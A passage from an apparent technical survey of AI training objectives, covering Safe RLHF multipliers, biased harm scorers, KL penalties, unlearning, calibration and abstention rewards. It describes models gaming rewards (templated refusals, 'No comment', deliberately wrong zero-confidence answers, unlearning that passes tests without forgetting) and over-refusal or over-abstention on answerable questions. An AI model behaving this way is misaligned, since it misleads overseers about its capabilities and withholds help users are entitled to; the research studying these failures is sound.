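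The scale also gives a curt refusal 1, general safety education 2 and useful alternatives 3. A model could therefore gain a point on malicious prompts by adding the same paragraph of sensible advice to every refusal. GPT-5's printed reply to the pyrotechnics question is more specific, offering to draft a checklist of specifications to request from a supplier. But the formula doesn't require redirections to be specific. If the helpfulness model gave 0.6 to any courteous redirection, one template would earn 0.6 everywhere. A full answer to a harmless prompt should score higher, and the gains on harmless prompts suggest that GPT-5 did not settle on a template there. The risk is greater on malicious prompts, where no full answer is available. Kim and Kumar tested SEAR by having a judge match a piece of reasoning to one of ten prompts, and the same test applied to redirections would detect a template.

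### Limiting harm with a multiplier

A product gives helpfulness and safety symmetrical roles. A constraint instead sets a limit on harm and asks for the most helpful model within it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought this idea to language models. Their crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and agreed with one another more often (69.0% and 66.5%) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%). From these labels the researchers trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. The task is then

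$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

where $d$ sets how strict the limit is. Training handles the limit with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a weight on the cost that changes during the run. The model maximizes $R - \lambda C$. While the average cost is over the limit, $\lambda$ rises and safety counts for more. Once the average is back under the limit, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness regains its influence. A model that refuses everything meets the limit easily, but it loses to any helpful model that also meets it.

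Dai and colleagues compared this moving multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 also did worse than the moving multiplier. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on their evaluation prompts. Human judges also preferred the final model for its helpfulness, so the safety did not come from blanket refusal.

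However, the multiplier can overshoot because it reacts to harm after it occurs. It keeps growing while the model is over the limit, so by the time the model refuses often enough, the weight on safety may be so large that refusals go on increasing. The multiplier then shrinks, harm returns, and the cycle repeats. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives a simple mathematical case in which standard updates of this sort spiral away from the solution. The average over the whole run may still be correct, but developers release the final model.

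Li and colleagues also built a toy problem with two responses, a useful one that earns a reward of 1 and a useless one that earns 0. The limit allows the useful response at most 30% of the time. The model starts at exactly 30%, which is already the best solution, but standard updates with a large step size drive it away. To correct this, they adjust the multiplier $\lambda$ in proportion to $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, where $g_t$ is the current gap between the cost and its limit and $g_{t-1}$ is the previous gap. If the excess cost falls from 0.10 to 0.06, the ordinary rule still raises $\lambda$ in proportion to 0.06, but the corrected rule uses only 0.02 because the excess is already shrinking.

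Researchers trained Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF's published reward and cost models, using both the standard method and a corrected version. The corrected version met the safety constraint, while the standard one ended up less safe. The researchers deliberately chose large steps to destabilize the standard method, and they scored the results with learned models instead of human judges. The experiment shows that oscillation can ruin a run, but not how often it affects ordinary runs.

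### When the limit measures the wrong thing

A limit is only as reliable as the score it applies to. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, studied this with Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images. Han set 10% limits on how often the model gave actionable help with harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. If both rates were measured perfectly, a model that refused everything would meet the limit on harm but exceed the limit on refusals by 90 percentage points.

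An automatic scorer estimates both rates during training. Suppose the true rate of some event is $h$ and the scorer's average is $h + b$, where $b$ is its bias. If the multiplier settles at a value between zero and its cap, the scorer's average must equal the limit $\varepsilon$, so

$$h = \varepsilon - b$$

The scorer in Han's main experiments estimated the refusal rate on harmless prompts at 18% when the labelled rate was 2%. With this overestimate of 16 percentage points, a model could meet the 10% limit only if its actual refusal rate were minus 6%, which is impossible. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising although the model hardly refused anything, and the pressure against refusing undid much of the effect of the limit on harm. Overestimating harm would instead push the model towards refusing everything.

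Ranking answers correctly doesn't protect against this error. Han also tested raising a scorer's probabilities to the power 0.3, which inflates them but keeps their order. Both multipliers rose to their maximum of 10 in all three runs. Cubing the probabilities instead made the model look safe enough from the start, so the harm multiplier fell to zero and the limit had no lasting effect. To correct the scorer, Han labels a few hundred training responses and fits a correction that makes the scorer's averages match the labels. The correction applies only to the limits and their penalties. The basic reward keeps the raw score because the corrected scores have many ties, which would remove the differences GRPO learns from.

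GRPO adds a problem of its own. On a harmful prompt, Han's reward for response $i$ is $1 - (1 + \lambda) p_i$, where $p_i$ is its harm score. The advantage is therefore

$$A_i = -\frac{(1+\lambda)(p_i - \bar p)}{(1+\lambda)\,\text{std}(p)} = -\frac{p_i - \bar p}{\text{std}(p)}$$

The multiplier cancels. It climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7 in these runs without making the model safer. Harmful responses to attacks stood at 10.2% with the limits and 8.9% with no limits at all. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a related problem, in which changing one multiplier also alters the influence of the other terms because they share a denominator. It recommends standardizing each objective separately and applying the multipliers afterwards. Han's best results used that method:

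| Model | Harmful responses to attacks | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits with the raw scorer | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits with the corrected scorer | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| No training, only an instruction to decline harmful requests | 5.0% | 25% |

With the instruction alone, the untrained model was nearly as safe as the best trained one, but it refused about six times as many harmless prompts. These prompts were chosen because they look risky. There were only 100 of them, so the smaller differences in the last column mean little.

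Han also tested whether a strict limit brings back over-refusal, as the limit of 0.99 did in the earlier example by leaving only policy A. With a different scorer, limits on harm of 20%, 10% and 5% led to actual harm rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%, and refusals of harmless prompts stayed between 2% and 4%. At the strictest limit, the multiplier was still rising when the run ended after 80 steps, but it settled in a run of 120 steps. The limit on refusals had little effect, however. With the corrected scorer, its multiplier stayed near zero because the ordinary reward for answering harmless prompts already kept refusals low. Han's experiments are good evidence on how to control harm, but they don't show that a limit on refusals can stop a collapse that is already under way.

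Safe RLHF's own cost model may be biased towards finding harm. If a cost model counts refusals as harmful, the multiplier can keep rising even after the language model has stopped helping anyone. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that Safe RLHF's cost model gave an unsafe score to a reply that called social engineering dangerous and told the user not to attempt it. They also tested the cost model on 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model. It accepted only 94 as safe, although a human expert confirmed at least 714 were. Dai and colleagues had reported accuracies of 85% to 96% for their cost models on their own data. Pandit and colleagues' test set contains many jailbreaks and sensitive words, which may explain part of the difference.

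They blame the cost model's training, which combines a safe-or-unsafe label for each response with comparisons between responses. Five harmless answers to a prompt supply five labels but ten comparisons, and each comparison must rank one harmless answer as more harmful than the other. Enough of these comparisons can make the cost model score a harmless answer as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues train a classifier on the labels alone and replace the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty, $\lambda \max(0, \mathbb{E}[C] - d)$, where $d$ is now the highest average cost allowed. The penalty is zero once the model meets the limit, so the model gains nothing from refusing more than it has to.

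If rewards run from 0 to $R_{\max}$, a fixed weight of at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$ guarantees that the best solution exceeds the limit by no more than $\epsilon$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and an excess of 0.01, that means a weight of 100. While the model is over the limit, a weight that large makes reducing cost almost the only thing that matters, and refusing is the easiest way to reduce it. In practice, the researchers use a moderate weight without the guarantee. Human judges preferred their model to Safe RLHF's on helpfulness (a 54% win rate) and harmlessness (59%). On the XSTest benchmark, people counted 225 appropriate answers to harmless prompts from the new model and 221 from the old one, so the old cost model's flaws had not made the old policy refuse much more.

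### Limits on each prompt

The limits so far apply to averages. A model that may refuse 10% of harmless requests could refuse every question about medication and still comply, provided that such questions are rare enough. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, impose limits on individual prompts. For a refusal $y_r$, they require

$$\pi(y_r \mid x) \ge \varepsilon_U \text{ for every harmful } x, \qquad \pi(y_r \mid x) \le \varepsilon_H \text{ for every harmless } x$$

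Within these limits, training keeps the model as close as possible to a reference model that is helpful but unsafe. A model that refuses everything exceeds the ceiling on refusals for every harmless prompt. The ceiling covers only the refusals that the developer has specified, so a model could still decline using different wording, but the reference model rarely does that, and training penalizes departures from it.

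Every training example has its own multiplier, so if a single mislabelled prompt makes the limits impossible to satisfy together, its multiplier could grow until it distorts the whole run. Hounie and colleagues let training loosen the limit on any example by an amount $u$, but add a penalty proportional to the average of $u^2$. Because the penalty is quadratic, one violation of 0.2 is penalized twice as much as two violations of 0.1 combined, which discourages severe failures more than slight ones. They tested the method on small models in three tasks, including safe instruction following, and found fewer severe violations with performance largely intact.

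*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) takes the opposite approach and trains the model under a stricter safety limit than it has to meet, because a safety estimate from a finite set of prompts may be too optimistic. The method then tests whether the model meets the real limit with high confidence. The paper reports gains in both harmlessness and helpfulness for three models with up to about 3 billion parameters. However, the stricter limit shrinks the set of acceptable models and risks excluding the useful ones first. The final test checks only safety, so a model that refuses everything would pass it.

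### What a KL penalty preserves

All these methods depend on the scores, and a KL penalty seems to give some protection against bad ones. If the starting model answers questions usefully, penalizing departures from it ought to keep the trained model from refusing everything. The amount of protection depends on $\beta$, the penalty's coefficient.

If training reaches the best possible solution to an objective with reward $r$ and a KL penalty, the trained model is

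$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each response keeps its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) relates it to the Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and notes that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it.

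Suppose that, for some sensitive but legitimate question, the reference model refuses 10% of the time, answers safely 40% of the time and answers unsafely 50% of the time. The grader gives the refusal 1, the safe answer 0.9 and the unsafe answer 0. It has a slight bias towards refusal, perhaps because a long safe answer contains a few alarming words. The optimal policies are:

| $\beta$ | Refuses | Answers safely | Answers unsafely |
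|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 56.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.2 | 28.9% | 70.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 40.5% | 59.5% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 99.98% | 0.02% | practically 0 |

At $\beta = 1$ the penalty preserves useful answers but also many unsafe ones. At 0.01 the model collapses into refusing, even though the grader scored the safe answer nearly as high as the refusal. A value around 0.2 works well in this case, but a developer would have to know the size of the grader's bias to pick it in advance.

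The pattern follows from the ratio of refusals to safe answers, which starts at 0.10/0.40. The optimum multiplies this ratio by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the reward for a refusal minus the reward for a safe answer. If $\Delta$ is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1 at $\beta = 1$, 2.7 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 22,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. At $\beta = 0.001$, which Kim and colleagues used for TARS, a reward advantage of only 0.0014 for refusals would make them as common as safe answers. TARS avoided this on harmless prompts because its reward there favoured useful replies by a wide margin.

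If the grader scored refusals and safe answers equally, their ratio would stay at 1 to 4 for any $\beta$. With a small $\beta$, the model would refuse 20% of the time, answer safely 80% of the time and hardly ever answer unsafely. If the grader slightly preferred the safe answer, refusals would disappear instead. Correcting a small bias in the grader can therefore reduce refusals more than any choice of $\beta$.

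GRPO amplifies such biases because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If half of a group's responses are refusals scoring 1 and half are safe answers scoring 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.05 and the advantages are 1 and −1. The gap grows from 0.1 to 2, so the penalty has to offset an incentive to refuse that is twenty times as strong.

A model's answers may lose variety even when all valid answers score equally. The formula assumes that the model can represent any distribution, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines what happens when it can't. For a pass-or-fail reward, the ideal policy gives valid answers in the same proportions as the reference model. A neural network may be unable to reproduce that mixture exactly, but it can easily learn to give one valid answer every time. When $\beta$ is small, a gain in validity outweighs almost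 any loss of variety, so the paper predicts that training concentrates on fewer and fewer answers despite the penalty. The prediction is qualitative, but it fits the stock refusals described in the previous section, since a stock refusal is a valid response to any harmful prompt.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this pressure to maximizing average reward. The KL penalty opposes the pressure but does not remove it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, which reduces the advantage of common outcomes and leads the model to choose outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the example above, the model would then refuse about 53% of the time (1/1.9). This avoids a complete collapse, but the model would still refuse five times as often as it did at the start. If the grader gave partial credit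 to unsafe answers, the model would also keep producing some of them.

The reference model also limits what the penalty can do. Because the formula multiplies by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, any behaviour the reference never shows has zero probability at the optimum too. If the starting model already refuses nearly everything, a strong penalty helps keep it that way.

### Forgetting without destroying the model

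Unlearning aims to remove particular material, such as private data or dangerous knowledge, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. A language model learns by lowering the loss $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ on its training text, and gradient ascent raises that loss on the text to forget, called the forget set. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that this objective has no upper limit. Reducing the probability of the unwanted text from 0.5 to 0.01 raises the loss from 0.7 to 4.6, and reducing it to one in ten billion raises the loss to 23.

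Gradient ascent also doesn't weaken as the unwanted text becomes less likely. For a single token with probability $p$, it lowers the token's raw score in proportion to $1 - p$, which approaches its maximum as $p$ approaches zero. Training therefore keeps changing parameters that the rest of the model's knowledge also depends on. A model that produces only noise gives the unwanted text a tiny probability, and the objective does not penalize the noise. This is the same failure as policy A, with noise in place of refusals. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradient ascent destroyed a model's general usefulness within tens of steps.

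Negative preference optimization, or NPO, limits the damage by making the push fade. Let $\rho$ be the probability of the unwanted text divided by its probability before unlearning. The loss that *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) gives for NPO can then take the form

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \rho^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\beta$ now controls how soon the push fades. Training minimizes this loss, which cannot go below zero. Relative to gradient ascent, the strength of the push is $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$. That equals 1 at the start, when $\rho = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, it drops to about 0.02 once the text has become $10^{20}$ times less likely. For a 50-token passage, that requires each token to become only about 2.5 times less likely on average.

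Another bounded loss trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the unwanted answer. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that the model can then give this reply to questions it should still answer. Such a model would resemble the useless assistant described in *Constitutional AI*. *Unlearners Can Lie* also attributes spurious "I don't know" replies to gradient ascent and NPO, although neither method trains the model to use that phrase.

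Most methods therefore add a retain term, the ordinary training loss on material the model should keep. The full objective is $\mathcal{L}_f + \lambda \mathcal{L}_r$, where $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the forget loss, $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the retain loss, and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. The retain term penalizes the model for outputting noise, but it can also stop the model from forgetting properly.

Yin and colleagues tested 14 unlearning methods on three sizes of Llama 3, using TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They compared each unlearned model with a reference model that had never seen the data to be forgotten. They measured each model's margin, the log-probability of the correct token minus that of the most likely alternative, at the point in the answer where the model was least certain. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and size, the margin stayed above the reference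 model's, so the unlearned model still favoured the supposedly forgotten answer more than the reference did. In the exception, which combined gradient ascent with a retain term, the margin fell below the reference model's only because the model lost its general abilities.

The explanation is clearest for losses like NPO, where the forget term weakens during training but the retain term does not. About 44% of the two-word sequences in TOFU's forget questions and answers also occur in the material to keep, so protecting that material partly protects what the model should forget. Training settles where the two terms balance, and running it longer doesn't move that point.

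For every method tested, fine-tuning the unlearned models on just 20 examples from the forget set substantially restored their answers to other forgotten questions. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, also warns that gradient ascent and NPO may redistribute knowledge inside a model when they appear to have removed it. Bounding the loss prevents the model from forgetting everything, but it can lead to another useless solution, in which the model passes the forgetting test despite having forgotten very little.

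Yin and colleagues propose a loss with a target instead. Their method, margin calibration, pushes the model's margin down while it is above the reference model's and eases off once it is below. A KL penalty on unrelated instructions limits the damage elsewhere. The method reduced the average overlap between the attacked models' answers and the forgotten text from 0.41 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the models also lost some of the knowledge they were meant to keep. It also overshot the target on the smallest Llama model, where margins ended up about 31 log units below the reference on average, far lower than in a model that had never seen the text. Such strong avoidance can itself reveal the forgotten text. On standard tests for detecting whether a model has seen a text, only 6 of the 14 methods moved closer to chance after the extra training, because many of the others had gone past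 it.

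## Honesty objectives that can be met by saying nothing

An objective that only penalizes false statements rewards a model for answering "I don't know" to every question. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models on 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. It counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would be rated perfectly truthful. To expose such a model, the benchmark also rates whether each answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty the question raises.

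The best model tested on TruthfulQA, a version of GPT-3, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. A human participant scored 94% and 87%. Changing the prompt considerably changed how often GPT-3 was truthful, but not how often it was both truthful and informative, so the prompts that raised truthfulness seem mainly to have made the model less committal. Larger models were generally less truthful and more informative. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", which scores better on truthfulness alone than the largest model's prediction of seven years of bad luck.

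### Why calibration alone proves little

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence. A model is calibrated if 70% of the statements to which it assigns a confidence of 0.7 are true, and likewise at every other level. But if 60% of the statements in a set are true, a model that assigns 0.6 to every one is perfectly calibrated, even if it ignores their content.

The Brier score is the average of $(q - a)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $a$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower is better. The constant forecaster gets $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$. To see where that number comes from, group the statements by stated confidence. Let $w_k$ be the share of statements in group $k$, $q_k$ the confidence given to them, $a_k$ the fraction that are true, and $\bar a$ the fraction true overall. Then

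$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (q_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a (1 - \bar a)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}$$

Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates true statements from false ones.

| Forecaster, when 60% of statements are true | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
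| Always says 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Always says 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 0.9 for half and 0.3 for half, correctly calibrated | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Knows every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a statement has probability $p$ of being true, the expected score for reporting $q$ is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, where lower is better. Honest reporting sets $q = p$, which makes the first term zero, and knowledge that moves $p$ towards 0 or 1 shrinks the second. The constant forecaster, who gives every statement the same probability, is honest but gets a worse expected score than an honest forecaster who can tell which statements are more likely to be true.

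This protection works only if someone else wrote the statements. A language model usually rates its own answers, so it can choose $\bar a$. If it answers every question wrongly and reports a confidence of 0, its Brier score is perfect.

### Rewarding correctness and confidence together

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model already trained for accuracy and rewarded it only for its Brier score. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

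Their own method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds a reward for correctness:

$$r = a - (q - a)^2$$

If a model has probability $p$ of being right and reports confidence $q = p$, its expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which always rises with accuracy. With the Brier term alone, the expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, so whenever $p$ is below one half, the model can increase its expected reward by making its answer less likely to be right.

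Some other proper scoring rules would not work in place of the Brier score. The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors without limit. Combined with the same correctness reward, it gives an honest model with probability $p$ of being right an expected reward of $p + p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. This is negative until $p$ reaches about 0.65, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next. The prompt also allowed the model to answer −1 with a confidence of 0. The model trained with the logarithmic score did so almost every time, which gave it zero accuracy and perfect calibration. The model trained with the Brier score kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time.

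For the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with a variant of GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the key paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so the model would often have reason to be unsure. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bands. The last column shows the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

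| Reward | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | Separation (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| RLCR with logarithmic score | 59.5% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Brier score only, whole response | 0% | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Brier score only, confidence part of the response | 62.0% | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

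The logarithmic score did not cause a collapse here. Damani and colleagues think whether it does depends on the data and the size of the model, and the HotpotQA prompt also did not mention that the model could avoid answering. In the last row, they preserved accuracy by applying the calibration reward only to the part of the response that discusses and states confidence. But the model's Brier score of 0.24 is the same as that of a model that is right 62% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.62, so it had learned little more than its own average accuracy.

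RLCR did better, but its calibration error overstates the improvement. At its accuracy, always stating the base rate would give a Brier score of 0.235, so its score of 0.21 implies a resolution of about 0.03. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from the model no longer claiming near-certainty about everything. On six other datasets, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, against 0.46 for the model trained on correctness alone. RLCR was also slightly more accurate on them.

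### Setting a price on errors

A simpler scheme gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-c$ for an error. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p - c(1-p)$ from answering, which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Suppose a model faces 100 questions and knows its chances: 90% on 40 of them, 60% on 30 and 20% on the other 30.

| Penalty $c$ | Confidence needed | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Best score |
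|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 70 | 54 | 16 | 38 |
| 3 | 75% | 40 | 36 | 4 | 24 |
| 19 | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should guess even when it is almost certainly wrong. With a penalty of 19, it should say nothing, although it could answer 40 questions with 90% accuracy. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. A penalty of 100 requires 99% confidence to answer, which most doctors would not have.

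Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with GRPO and a penalty of 1. They used questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, and varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is $v$, answering pays when $p$ exceeds $(1+v)/2$. For Llama-3.1-8B with access to retrieved documents, the results on CRAG were:

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
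|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (same as an error) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Treating abstentions as errors nearly eliminated them. Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 reduced errors by 7.5 percentage points and correct answers by 1.1, but raising it again to 0.5 removed more correct answers than errors. Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward is best. However, they score the models by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which values an abstention at zero, just as the neutral reward does. If an abstention were worth half as much to the user as a correct answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would outscore the neutral one by 51.6 to 49.2.

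The comparison also included R-Tuning, an older supervised method. It samples 256 answers to each training question and, if none is right, trains the model to say "I don't know". After this training on CRAG, the model abstained on 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before. It also made the fewest errors of any model in the comparison, so it would have ranked first on a test that counted only errors. The model had learned to say "I don't know" even to questions it could answer, much as models trained to refuse harmful requests come to refuse harmless ones too.

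### How an error penalty can silence a model

The threshold $c/(1+c)$ describes how an ideal player would behave, but training may not produce that behavior. In the 100-question example with a penalty of 3, the best possible score is 24. But a model that cannot yet tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones scores −60 if it answers everything and 0 if it stays silent.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that a model can get stuck there. Let the model answer with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and let $v_0$ be the value of $v$ before training. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the gradient for one question is

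$$\sigma'(v)\left[(1+c)p - c - \beta(v - v_0)\right]$$

The first part of the bracket pushes towards the right decision, and the last part pulls the model back towards its starting behaviour. Both are multiplied by $\sigma'(v)$, which is about 0.01 when the model answers 1% of the time and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. The KL penalty therefore has little effect once the model has almost stopped answering, which is when it is most needed. If every question had its own $v$, training would still find the right threshold when $\beta$ is small. In a real model the questions share parameters, so losses on hard questions can also lower $v$ on easy ones. As the model answers less, its average reward rises from negative values towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

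Che and colleagues tested this on trivia questions with two Qwen2.5 models, using a mix of questions on which answering everything loses points. Each response had to begin with a token marking it as an answer or a refusal. On 500 held-out questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten updates. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control run that removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. The 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates, answered almost nothing for about 6,000 more, and then partly recovered.

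GRPO adds a distortion when answers become rare. If a group contains one wrong answer and seven abstentions, the wrong answer's advantage is $-\sqrt{7}$ whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the penalty cancels out, as the multiplier did in Han's experiments. The effective confidence threshold for answering becomes 50%, so a developer who set $c = 9$ to require 90% confidence would train the model to answer questions on which it is only 60% sure.

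TruthRL did not collapse. Che and colleagues note that it used a penalty of 1, which GRPO leaves unchanged, and they suspect that answering every question did not lose points on its training data. The Llama results with retrieval fit that explanation, since the model began with more right answers than wrong ones. The results for Qwen2.5-7B without retrieval fit less well, because it started at 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong on CRAG but after training still answered about a third of the questions, three-quarters of them correctly. The collapse may depend on the forced choice at the first token, and Che and colleagues have not tested refusals in free text.

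Their remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, then withhold low-confidence answers after deployment. The reward resembles RLCR's but gives correctness twice the weight. RLCR's expected reward of $p^2$ is almost flat near zero, so a model that gets nearly everything wrong gains little reward by improving. Doubling the weight makes the expected reward $p + p^2$ (plus a constant), which rises even near zero. With this reward, the larger model answered 98% of questions and was right on 94%. A small probe read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the result may not carry over to confidence stated in words.

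Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, also move the decision outside the model. They first tested whether TruthRL is better than its own starting model at choosing when to abstain, withholding the starting model's least consistent answers until both models answered the same share of questions. For both models, about 84% of the unanswered questions were ones the starting model had got wrong. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers. When they instead trained a model purely for accuracy and added a confidence threshold afterwards, its error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's on average, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The improvement is small, but a developer can adjust the threshold without retraining. In their experiments, changing TruthRL's abstention reward barely affected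 its answer rate, although it had a considerable effect in Wei and colleagues' own.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Most developers face the opposite pressure, toward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of grading models teaches them to bluff. Pretraining leaves gaps because a model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, from the rest of its data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but a test that marks answers only right or wrong sets $c = 0$, so guessing always beats abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

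*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini by answering nearly everything, although it got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors. The researchers propose that existing benchmarks state in each question how errors are penalized, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini on accuracy under such instructions.

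The diagnosis has some independent support. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a test across 20 datasets in which training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. But grading may not be the only cause. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two further explanations as complementary to this one: human raters reward agreeable answers, and a theorem holds that no computable model can be right about everything. Kalai and colleagues answer the second by describing a program that uses a calculator and a fixed list of facts, and otherwise says "I don't know". This program never hallucinates, but it is close to the useless model that this approach has to avoid.

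Stating the penalty also helps only if models respond to it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested nine open models with a stated confidence threshold of 75%. A model that always abstained would score 0. Six models scored clearly below 0, two were too close to 0 to call, and only one scored above it. When the researchers applied the threshold to the models' own estimates of whether their answers were true, all nine scored above 0, some only barely.

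Some current models already abstain too much, and a benchmark that rewards abstention could make this worse. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the correct answer among the options and then with a wrong one in its place. A model that knew the subject would seldom abstain in the first test and usually abstain in the second. In the first test, Gemini models abstained on about 6% of questions, Claude models on 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average.

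## Compression objectives that discard everything

Some safety methods deliberately discard part of what a model reads. A filter may delete the words that disguise a harmful request, and a reward model may ignore features of an answer, such as its length, that have little to do with quality. Because the training objective rewards discarding information, it also needs a term that rewards keeping what matters. If that term is too weak, the system scores best by keeping nothing, much as TARS's reasoning shrank when the reward did not encourage it.

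### The information bottleneck

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For variables $A$ and $B$, in bits,

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

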